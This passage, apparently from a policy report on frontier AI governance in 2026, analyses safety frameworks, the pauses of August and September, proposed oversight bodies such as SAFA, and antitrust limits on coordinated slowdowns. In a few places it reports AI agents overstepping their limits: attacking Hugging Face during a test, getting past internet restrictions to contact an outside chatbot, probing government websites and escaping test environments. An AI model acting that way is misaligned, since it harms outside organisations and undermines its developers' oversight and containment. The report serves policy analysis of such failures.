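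*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the quality of companies' promises, not whether they had kept them. It scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would have scored 52 percent. Most frameworks did not specify how much risk was acceptable or at what point the company would pause development.

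The scores are low partly because the standards come from older industries, which have had decades to learn how to measure their risks. Several companies have also changed their frameworks since they were scored. But the gap between 35 and 52 percent is harder to excuse, because every practice needed to close it was already in use at another AI company. A forum that spreads good practice could help narrow that gap even if it cannot impose sanctions.

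A company can do well on one of these studies and badly on the other, so an evaluator of the Accord should judge the companies' minimum internal standards before checking whether the companies meet them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some safety policies allow a company to relax its safeguards if a competitor does. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

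A reasonable argument for the clause is that one company's restrictions may protect few people if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. Like the threats in the earlier invented example, the clause could also discourage a rival from lowering its standards, but only if the rival cares how OpenAI responds. Otherwise, one careless developer could lower standards across the industry, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether that had happened.

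In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace.

That concern is plausible, but the new condition makes the promise much less useful. At most one company can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would have to stop, and in a close race none would. Such a rule needs a second part covering what companies will do together when none of them is far ahead.

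ARI describes the underlying problem as developers' ability to revise their safety commitments at will. A collaborative could allow changes but require notice, written reasons and an outside review before a weaker rule takes effect. Anthropic's rivals and the government would then have seen its change before the company relied on it.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Both companies paused some of their work only months after Anthropic weakened its pledge. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

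| 2026 | Company | What it paused or withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, for two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber tests, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models |
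| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describe the August pauses. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) explains that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

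Rivalry alone would have discouraged these pauses. OpenAI's September pause was especially risky commercially, because Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th. Rivalry may still have kept the pauses short and partial. Neither company has published what the pauses cost.

The White House was not asking for a pause either. Jay Clayton, who now leads the Super Intelligence Force, rejected the idea on 30 September, arguing that the United States should not back away while other countries developed the technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Other parts of government may have had more influence. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging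 Face, and a company under investigation has good reason to show that it takes a failure seriously.

Incidents involving OpenAI's own models best explain when it paused training. OpenAI announced its first pause four weeks after discovering that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The September pause came within days of an agent in training getting past internet restrictions and contacting an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

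ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Three companies are too few to prove much, and cautious companies may find more incidents and respond to them more seriously. But the pattern resembles that of Responsible Care, which seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. A developer whose agents escape faces lawsuits, investigators and angry customers, so it has its own reasons to stop. In November California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

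The pauses are therefore encouraging evidence that companies will respond to failures they can see and will suffer from themselves. They are much weaker evidence that companies would guard against a danger that gives no warning, or one that would mostly harm outsiders. A binding commitment would matter most in those cases, and Anthropic's February change made its commitment less binding.

OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training, which it had said it would do only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 26 November. Apollo's four-month assessment had been announced ten days earlier, so its findings could not have informed the decision to resume.

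## Proposals for a standing oversight body for frontier AI

When OpenAI decided in the autumn of 2026 that it was safe to resume training, no outside body had the job of checking that decision. Several heads of frontier developers now say such a body should exist. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants an AI version of FINRA, the industry-funded overseer of US brokers. According to press reports, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set one up without government oversight. Without that oversight, it would lack the legal backing that gives FINRA most of its power.

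### How FINRA works

US law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA. The brokerages fund FINRA, which writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled brokerage can no longer do business with the public. Responsible Care's members never faced a comparable threat, since a chemical company could leave the programme and go on making chemicals.

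The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board also has more public governors than industry governors, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

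Critics say that FINRA is still too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, who considers its fines too low and says some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules. SLCG Economic Consulting studied FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labeled none in the first year, although SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, so it may gain from doubts about FINRA, but Bennett has no such obvious interest.

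The courts have also limited what FINRA can do alone. FINRA tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast procedure, under which the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that this was probably unconstitutional, because a private body may exercise government power only under the government's supervision. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but it did not strike down FINRA as a whole.

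A private AI body with the legal power to block releases could face the same constitutional challenge. Blocking a model for months might ruin a start-up, as expulsion ruins a broker, so a court could require a government review first. The simplest solution would be for a federal agency to issue the order on the body's advice, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant that INPO has concerns about. A purely voluntary body would avoid the constitutional problem because it would have no government power, but it also could not block releases.

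### Hassabis's proposal of July 2026

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US standards body for the most capable models. The body would choose the benchmarks used to identify frontier models, then test those models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need to attract leading experts and pay for large amounts of computing. He told Axios that most of the board should be independent and that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

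At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough, though competition law might not allow this.

A standing body would appeal to developers partly because they would know the rules in advance. After the June export restrictions, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the return of its models with no established procedure. The White House's August framework already resembles the first stage of Hassabis's proposal, but a standing body could add permanent staff and published tests.

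The phrase "up to 30 days" would need to change, because it sets a maximum but no minimum. A developer that handed over its model two days before launch would still comply.

Hassabis is also vague about how voluntary testing would become compulsory. He does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, and developers that pay for the body would have a reason to keep saying they were not. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wants a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. The clearest roadmap would be a fixed date in law, which the EPA's nanomaterials programme lacked.

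### How the executive order stalled

Other technology executives quickly and publicly praised the proposal. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, called it a good starting point. Kahn relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan in which the SEC would supervise the new body.

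Kahn chose the SEC on the grounds that no other federal agency has explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. But NERC works under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, so Congress could likewise place an AI body under an agency that knows more about computer security than the SEC does.

The White House drafted an executive order for a new AI regulator, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had raised concerns in a call with President Trump in the week of 17 August. The White House was then still considering two options, a body like FINRA and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's.

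*Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Its unnamed sources say that Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke to Trump separately, and that they worried about who would sit on the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up.

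If this account is right, Musk praised the plan in public and argued against it in private a few weeks later. Executives risk almost nothing by endorsing a plan publicly, so their endorsements are weak evidence that a company will join an oversight body or pay for it.

### The plan for SAFA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without the government. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

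According to 李's fuller summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, qualify auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI.

Most of what is publicly known about these events comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously:

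| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working on a standards body | OpenAI, publicly |
| They had discussed it before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on 12 September | Unnamed sources |
| Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk stalled the government's version | Unnamed sources |
| The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first | Unnamed sources |
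| SAFA's name, timetable and tasks | Unnamed sources |

The claim about the earlier talks comes from The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. If the claim is accurate, the companies did not come up with the plan in response to that month's public alarm.

SAFA does not appear to have launched as of early December 2026. CNA reports that signatories to the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Unless SAFA starts very soon, companies will choose their first auditors before it can say who is qualified.

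In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without such powers, SAFA would resemble Responsible Care in the 1990s more than FINRA. With a few large members, it might still work reasonably well against accidents that would hurt the developers, but the public would have less reason to rely on it for protection from harms that fall mostly on outsiders.

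According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made the broader criticism that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding a new institution, whether or not it solves the problem. The three companies already belong to the forum, so they should explain what SAFA could do that the forum cannot.

### Other proposals

Hassabis's rivals have proposed different kinds of oversight body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency like the FAA, with the power to block releases as soon as it is set up. Altman proposes a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The forum would certify countries and companies, and those that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and to markets.

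| Proposal | Who takes part | Main power | Role of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Tests models up to 30 days before release; could later keep those that fail off the US market | Supervises the body |
| SAFA | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with wider membership undecided | Sets standards and qualifies auditors | None |
| Amodei's agency | Frontier developers | Blocks dangerous releases from the first day | Runs the agency |
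| Altman's forum | Countries and companies | Certifies members and uses access to models and markets as leverage | The United States leads it |
| ARI's blueprint | Every developer the law covers | Holds developers' safety frameworks to a minimum standard | Sets the minimum |

The blueprint from ARI (2026) would fill a gap in the Illinois audit law, which lets a developer pass by following a weak framework it wrote itself. A federal minimum for these frameworks would give auditors a stricter standard to check. The blueprint could also be combined with any of the other proposals, since someone must decide what a framework has to contain whether a public agency or a private body does the testing.

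Amodei's proposal is formally the strongest, and the only one in the table with an immediate power to block. But the FAA had the power to block the 737 MAX and still approved it, because it misunderstood the aircraft's software. An AI agency would need enough expertise to know when to use that power.

A weaker kind of public testing is also possible. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a framework that would make CAISI's tests compulsory but give CAISI no power to stop a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. The institute points out that such a requirement depends on CAISI's ability to finish on time, so a government could weaken it without changing the law by not hiring enough testers.

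### Money and independence

Nguyen and colleagues raise five problems for an AI version of FINRA: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. They think that how the founders solve these problems matters more than which institution they copy.

An industry-funded body has been compared to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can afford to lose one. If five developers funded an AI body equally and were free to leave, it would have to consider the possible loss of a fifth of its budget before publishing a report that could damage one of them.

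The independent majority that Hassabis wants on the board would help, but the record of older bodies suggests it would not be enough. FINRA has a public majority, yet its own former enforcement chief considers its fines too low. INPO is strict even though its board is made up of industry executives, perhaps because nuclear operators share liability for one another's accidents. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a board's public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

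Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, developers would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions that serve the public interest would carry out the tests. Those institutions might combine the RAND Corporation's experience of classified research with the civil-rights expertise of a group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. The plan would give think tanks and campaign groups more influence, and Nguyen and colleagues work at think tanks themselves.

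The division is still sensible. Writing a standard costs far less than running large tests, so a government or foundation could afford to fund it. Industry influence on the standard would also be the hardest to detect later. A tester who goes easy on a model may leave a record that another tester can check, but nobody may notice if the standard omits a test for some danger.

SAFA would do badly by this measure, since the companies it judges would create it and shape its standards. 李 reports that the working group was considering Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers, and both have connections to OpenAI. Barnes runs METR, which now assesses OpenAI's training, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet contacted some candidates, and these two may be among the best-qualified people available. There may be few experts on frontier models who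 have never worked with a developer, which would make independent advisers hard to find.

### Secrets and public trust

A body that tested every frontier model would soon hold information that a hostile government would want, such as which models can break into a power grid and how. Nguyen and colleagues expect the body to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. FINRA's experience offers little guidance on this risk because, according to Nguyen and colleagues, its inspections have never produced information of that kind.

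One proposal would set three levels of disclosure before the first test. The public would see a rating, the developer would receive confidential findings, and only people with security clearance would learn the details of dangerous capabilities. The stated reason for setting the levels early is that governments tend to classify more and more information when nobody has defined the limits.

A public rating for each AI model would give outsiders more information than INPO's confidential grades do, while keeping the most dangerous details secret. This system would be harder for SAFA to run than for the body Hassabis proposes, which would work with federal agencies and national laboratories. As a private group, SAFA would need the government's help before its staff could see classified information about threats.

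An oversight body that keeps its evidence secret will find it harder to earn outsiders' trust. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would readily accept the judgement of a body that American companies fund. They propose reserved seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protected funding for research on harms such as loss of privacy.

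Giving allies seats is a good idea even if the body's only goal is to keep Americans safe, because dangerous models can come from anywhere. The case for covering a wider range of harms is less clear. A body that also judged a model's effects on jobs and inequality might have broader support, but it would have less time for catastrophic risks and would get drawn into disputes that testing cannot settle. Existing regulators could study many of those effects without early access to secret models, but few of them could test whether a model could help build a biological weapon.

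### Access, staff and what tests can show

Developers currently grant testers access one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers sign multiyear agreements tying their funding to model access, so that no company could quietly withdraw one while continuing the other. The agreements would also cover models that developers use only internally.

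Access to developers' internal work matters more than Hassabis's focus on releases suggests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when OpenAI had not offered them to the public for that purpose. A review of models shortly before release would not have prevented the attack. The body should therefore be able to inspect how developers contain their models during training and testing.

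CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, has had trouble keeping its leaders. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. Excluding everyone who has worked for an AI developer would protect CAISI from conflicts of interest, but it would rule out many of the people who know how to test frontier models. A better rule would let them join but bar them from evaluating their former employers for a few years.

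ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says that industry insiders doubt whether CAISI has the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models. They may be right, but their companies would have more influence over SAFA than over CAISI. Developers that worry about CAISI's capacity could support a fee to fund more public testers.

Even excellent testers could not prove that a model is safe. Suppose an AI agent does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. Testers who watched it complete 1,000 tasks would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would need to watch about 30,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the harmful behaviour at least once. If customers gave the agent a million tasks a day, it would cause serious harm about 100 times a day.

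That example assumes that the test tasks resemble what customers ask for and that testers recognise harm when they see it, but neither is certain. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks become too easy, results often come without a stated uncertainty, and a model can change after it has passed. They recommend that a new body describe its early results as provisional.

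Hassabis has partly anticipated these difficulties. He suggests updating the tests as often as every quarter and eventually building some that developers have never seen, so that companies cannot train models to pass them. Secret tests would be more informative, but a developer whose model failed one would struggle to contest the result. An appeals panel with access to the test could solve that.

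Because testing has limits, a model that passes may still be dangerous, so passing should not excuse a developer from monitoring its model or protect it from lawsuits. But if testers see an agent break out of its test environment, they can justify a delay without a precise estimate of how often it happens. A new body could therefore begin by vetoing models that show clearly dangerous behaviour, and leave harder judgements until its methods improve.

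### Whether small developers would be shut out

In September, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Start-ups and developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would find it much harder. Vice President JD Vance was also suspicious of AI companies that were "begging the government to regulate them".

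SAFA would be more vulnerable to this charge than Hassabis's original body. According to 李, SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to decide whose models need evaluation. The working group did not expect to cover Meta or many open-model developers in the first round, but if their models became capable enough, they could later come under SAFA standards written by three of their competitors.

Hassabis's proposal would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, which should protect most small companies from the cost of testing. Any organisation could join the frontier group by building a good enough model, and open-source representatives would sit on the board. The loudest opponents in Washington are large companies such as Meta and Nvidia. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and could lose sales if they slowed down. The opponents' worry about concentrated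 power could be justified even if they have selfish reasons for raising it.

The exemption creates a safety problem because Hassabis proposes raising the threshold as models improve. If the body reviewed only the ten most capable models, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would need a review this year. Two years later, an equally dangerous model might be exempt because ten others were more capable. Hassabis told Axios that open-source models could have such capabilities within 18 months.

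A fixed threshold would cover dangerous models, but also more small developers each year as powerful models became cheaper to build. The best compromise is probably to base the threshold on dangerous capabilities and charge developers according to their revenue. A start-up with a dangerous model would still need a review but would pay little. Large developers could cover most of the cost, as established drug makers do through annual charges on medicines already on the market.

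Open models need early review more than closed ones do. Hassabis expects developers to work with the body to fix critical problems found after release. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can do this by changing the model or switching it off, but the developer of an open model cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A body that exempted open models to look fair would leave out the releases that are hardest to reverse.

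ETV Bharat reports that Meta would rather make each company responsible for the safety of its own products. That would avoid both a cartel and a costly licensing process, and existing liability law gives companies some reason to take care. But the worst AI accidents might cause more damage than the responsible company's assets could cover. Leaving safety to each company also lets the least careful developer decide how much risk everyone else bears.

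### Which lessons from older industries carry over

All of these proposals except ARI's are openly modelled on an existing regulator. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* found that researchers were optimistic about such comparisons. Their optimism may come partly from the choice of examples. People who want a model for a new institution pick one with a good reputation, such as INPO, and have little reason to study the EPA's nanomaterials programme. A fair comparison would include the failures and an assessment of whether the conditions behind each success also exist in AI.

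| Older arrangement | What it depended on | Situation in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA | A law that makes brokers join | No such law for developers |
| INPO | Operators that barely competed, and a regulator that could close plants | Close rivals that need no US licence |
| Aviation safety reporting | Millions of comparable flights, many of them tracked by radar | Huge numbers of tasks, but developers hold most of the records |
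| Drug regulation | Permission to sell, and measures of harm that doctors accept | No US permission required, and no settled measures |

Lessons about incentives carry over best, because they concern what companies do when safety costs money. AI auditors are likely to face the same kind of pressure as Boeing's checkers did. A developer that disagreed with SAFA would have even less reason to give way than Peach Bottom's owner had, because no regulator would back SAFA.

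Inspection methods are harder to transfer to AI because regulators of older industries mostly know what to measure. FINRA can check whether a broker has taken a customer's money, and the FDA can count heart attacks among people who took a drug. AI testers have no agreed measure of a model's tendency to deceive its users.

The older regulators also had more time. INPO evaluates a plant every two years. An AI body that replaced its tests every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, would go through eight sets in that time. The FDA allows itself ten months to review a standard drug application and starts with the results of long trials. The body Hassabis proposes would have at most 30 days and would have to produce much of the evidence itself.

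Speed has some advantages. An airline may need decades of flights to see a rare failure, but testers can run an AI agent thousands of times in a day and repeat the exact conditions in which it failed. A developer can also correct a closed model much faster than Boeing can modify every 737. These advantages help most with failures that testers can reproduce and recognise, and much less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

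INPO's plant inspections are a better precedent for overseeing AI than the FAA's approval of aircraft designs, because INPO examined working habits, which change more slowly than AI models do. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend certifying developers' processes and monitoring continuously, instead of certifying one version of a model at one moment.

However, certifying companies' processes had no discernible effect in Responsible Care. An AI body should therefore compare a developer's procedures with evidence of what its models do, such as how often agents try to escape their test environments and how quickly staff notice. If escapes keep happening, the body should require changes even if the developer has followed every procedure.

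## What competition law lets AI companies agree on

SAFA's founders compete for the same customers, so the rules they write for each other could break competition law. US law generally allows rivals to share security warnings or test products together. An agreement to slow down development is much riskier legally, even if the companies want to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist have both proposed such agreements.

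### Why good intentions are not a defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as covering only unreasonable restraints, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the two tests they use. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

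The legal test a court applies often decides the case. According to Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*, a restriction should get the more lenient test if it is part of a legitimate joint project. Suppose two developers test each other's models and promise not to use what they learn to train their own. The promise restricts competition a little, but neither company would open its model to the other without it. If the two companies only agreed to delay both models, the agreement would support no joint project, so a court could find it illegal per se.

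Safety may not count as a benefit even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. One antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision may stop agencies from weighing competitive harm against safety. AI developers might then have to show that their agreement helps competition, for example by leading more customers to trust their models enough to buy them.

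The engineers' ban also protected their fees, and an AI pause could likewise benefit developers financially. Suppose three developers each plan to spend $10bn on their next model. A company that stops alone saves that money but may lose its customers to the other two. If all three stop together, each saves the money and probably keeps its customers, even if the pause makes nobody safer. Their willingness to pause together is therefore weak evidence that the danger is real. Another expert in the Chamber's survey warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

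### From sharing warnings to limiting development

| Cooperation, from safer to riskier | Main legal question | Useful safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities | Is the information purely technical? | Exclude prices, customers and plans |
| Sharing incident reports | Do the reports reveal unreleased products? | An independent body removes such details |
| Joint testing | Does the test need every restriction the companies accept? | Outside testers, with separate results for each company |
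| Common standards | Do they shut out rivals? | Open participation, published reasons and appeals |
| Agreed release delays | Why can't each company decide for itself? | A specific danger, a fixed end date and government involvement |
| Agreed limits on development | Is this simply an agreement to produce less? | A law or government order |

Sharing information about vulnerabilities is the safest kind of cooperation under antitrust law because it closely resembles sharing cyber threat information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law, said that sharing cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. According to Mondaq, their statement covered technical information such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. AI developers could use the same approach to warn each other about a prompt that bypasses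 several models' safeguards.

Incident reports need more care because they may reveal what an unreleased model can do or which customer the incident affected. The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange could remove these details before passing reports on, as MITRE does with airlines' data.

Companies left out of joint testing may have reason to complain. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners use a model called Mythos to look for security holes in critical infrastructure. *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that members had exclusive access to Mythos Preview and cites an analysis arguing that the arrangement could break the Sherman Act. There are good reasons not to give everyone a model that is skilled at hacking, but a consortium like this would be easier to defend if it published its membership criteria and let rejected companies appeal.

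Common standards can also exclude competitors. A company that helps choose a safety threshold influences when its rivals may launch their models. Mondaq recommends that companies keep making their own decisions, which in practice means they should be free to depart from a shared standard. That freedom also makes the standard easier to ignore. Responsible Care had too few sanctions, and antitrust law discourages competitors from imposing them on each other. If a public authority enforced the standard instead, it could deal with free riders and avoid much of the legal risk.

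Any developer can lawfully delay its own model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. An agreement among rivals to delay their models would be easiest to defend if they had found the same dangerous flaw in all of them and needed two weeks to fix it together. A general agreement to release models less often would be much harder to defend.

### Amodei's call to coordinate the pace

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published by Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps for slowing AI development. The first, placing independent evaluators inside companies, requires no agreement between rivals, and Anthropic committed to it on its own. The second would have developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits. The third would extend coordination to the rest of the world.

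The second step could include checkpoints. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate would need particular safety certifications before its developer could develop or deploy it further. Companies could also agree to limit the computing power they use, the kinds of training they run, or their use of AI to improve AI.

These options carry different legal risks. A checkpoint works like a safety standard, since a developer that passes it can continue as fast as it likes. Developers could compete to pass first. A cap on computing power would restrain every company no matter how safe its models were, so it looks much more like a limit on output.

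However, a checkpoint that no developer can pass has the same effect as a pause. Researchers have no settled way to show that a powerful model is safe, so developers could agree to require a certification that none of them knows how to obtain. To avoid this, they should let an outside body set the requirements and confirm that a careful developer could realistically meet them.

Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". In a footnote, he mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers. Holland & Knight note that a court would view companies much more favourably if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own development timetable. That would be worthwhile, but a developer that slowed down alone might still fall behind, which is the problem Amodei wants to solve.

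### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits on how powerful their models become. They would not cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone". *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect. Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

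Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. It equals one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct pieces. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model that always gave it one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Under a limit of 6, developers could not build the better model until they reached the milestone.

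This is legally riskier than one of Amodei's checkpoints because competitors would be agreeing to cap the quality of their products. The milestone also appears to depend on progress across the field, so a company might not be allowed to continue even if it made its own model safer. However, the agreement would end at a concrete milestone, which makes it easier to justify than an indefinite slowdown.

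The companies would need to show that the limit reduced the danger. Perplexity alone might not show this, because developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model after it has learned to predict text, and this can make the model better at hacking without lowering its perplexity. The "other measurements" Pachocki mentions could help fill this gap.

Enforcing the limit is also difficult because developers would want proof that their rivals were obeying it. If they exchanged results from unreleased models, they would learn much about each other's plans. An independent evaluator could instead measure every model on the same secret text and announce only whether each one was within the limit. This would protect the companies' secrets, but the agreement would still restrict what they could build. Pachocki's limits would be legally safer if Congress or a regulator imposed them.

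### Whether AI companies need an exemption

Four current and former enforcers have publicly doubted that AI companies need an antitrust exemption: Andrew Ferguson and Stanley Woodward from the Trump administration, and Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter from the Biden administration.

| Person | Role | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Suspects that companies want protection from competitors |
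| Stanley Woodward | Interim head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division | Thinks existing law leaves room for safety work, and offers to meet developers |
| Lina Khan | Former FTC chair | Says existing laws already cover dangerous products |
| Jonathan Kanter | Former head of the Antitrust Division | Says legitimate safety work needs no exemption |

Ferguson said in September that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also questioned the companies' sincerity. His worry is reasonable, because large developers could keep out smaller ones with rules they helped write. But it applies mainly to a broad exemption. Congress could exclude price agreements from the exemption and require any safety body to admit new developers on equal terms.

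According to Mondaq, Kanter argues that AI firms can make their products safe without coordinating. This is probably true of ordinary product safety, since a company can fix its own model. The argument is less convincing when each developer would accept a slower pace only if its rivals did too. Khan's position has a similar gap. Laws against defective products give companies a reason to be careful, but they do not stop a cautious company from losing business to a reckless one.

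Companies have asked for different amounts of protection. Amodei favoured a limited exemption, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Three weeks earlier, Woodward had said that no company had contacted his office.

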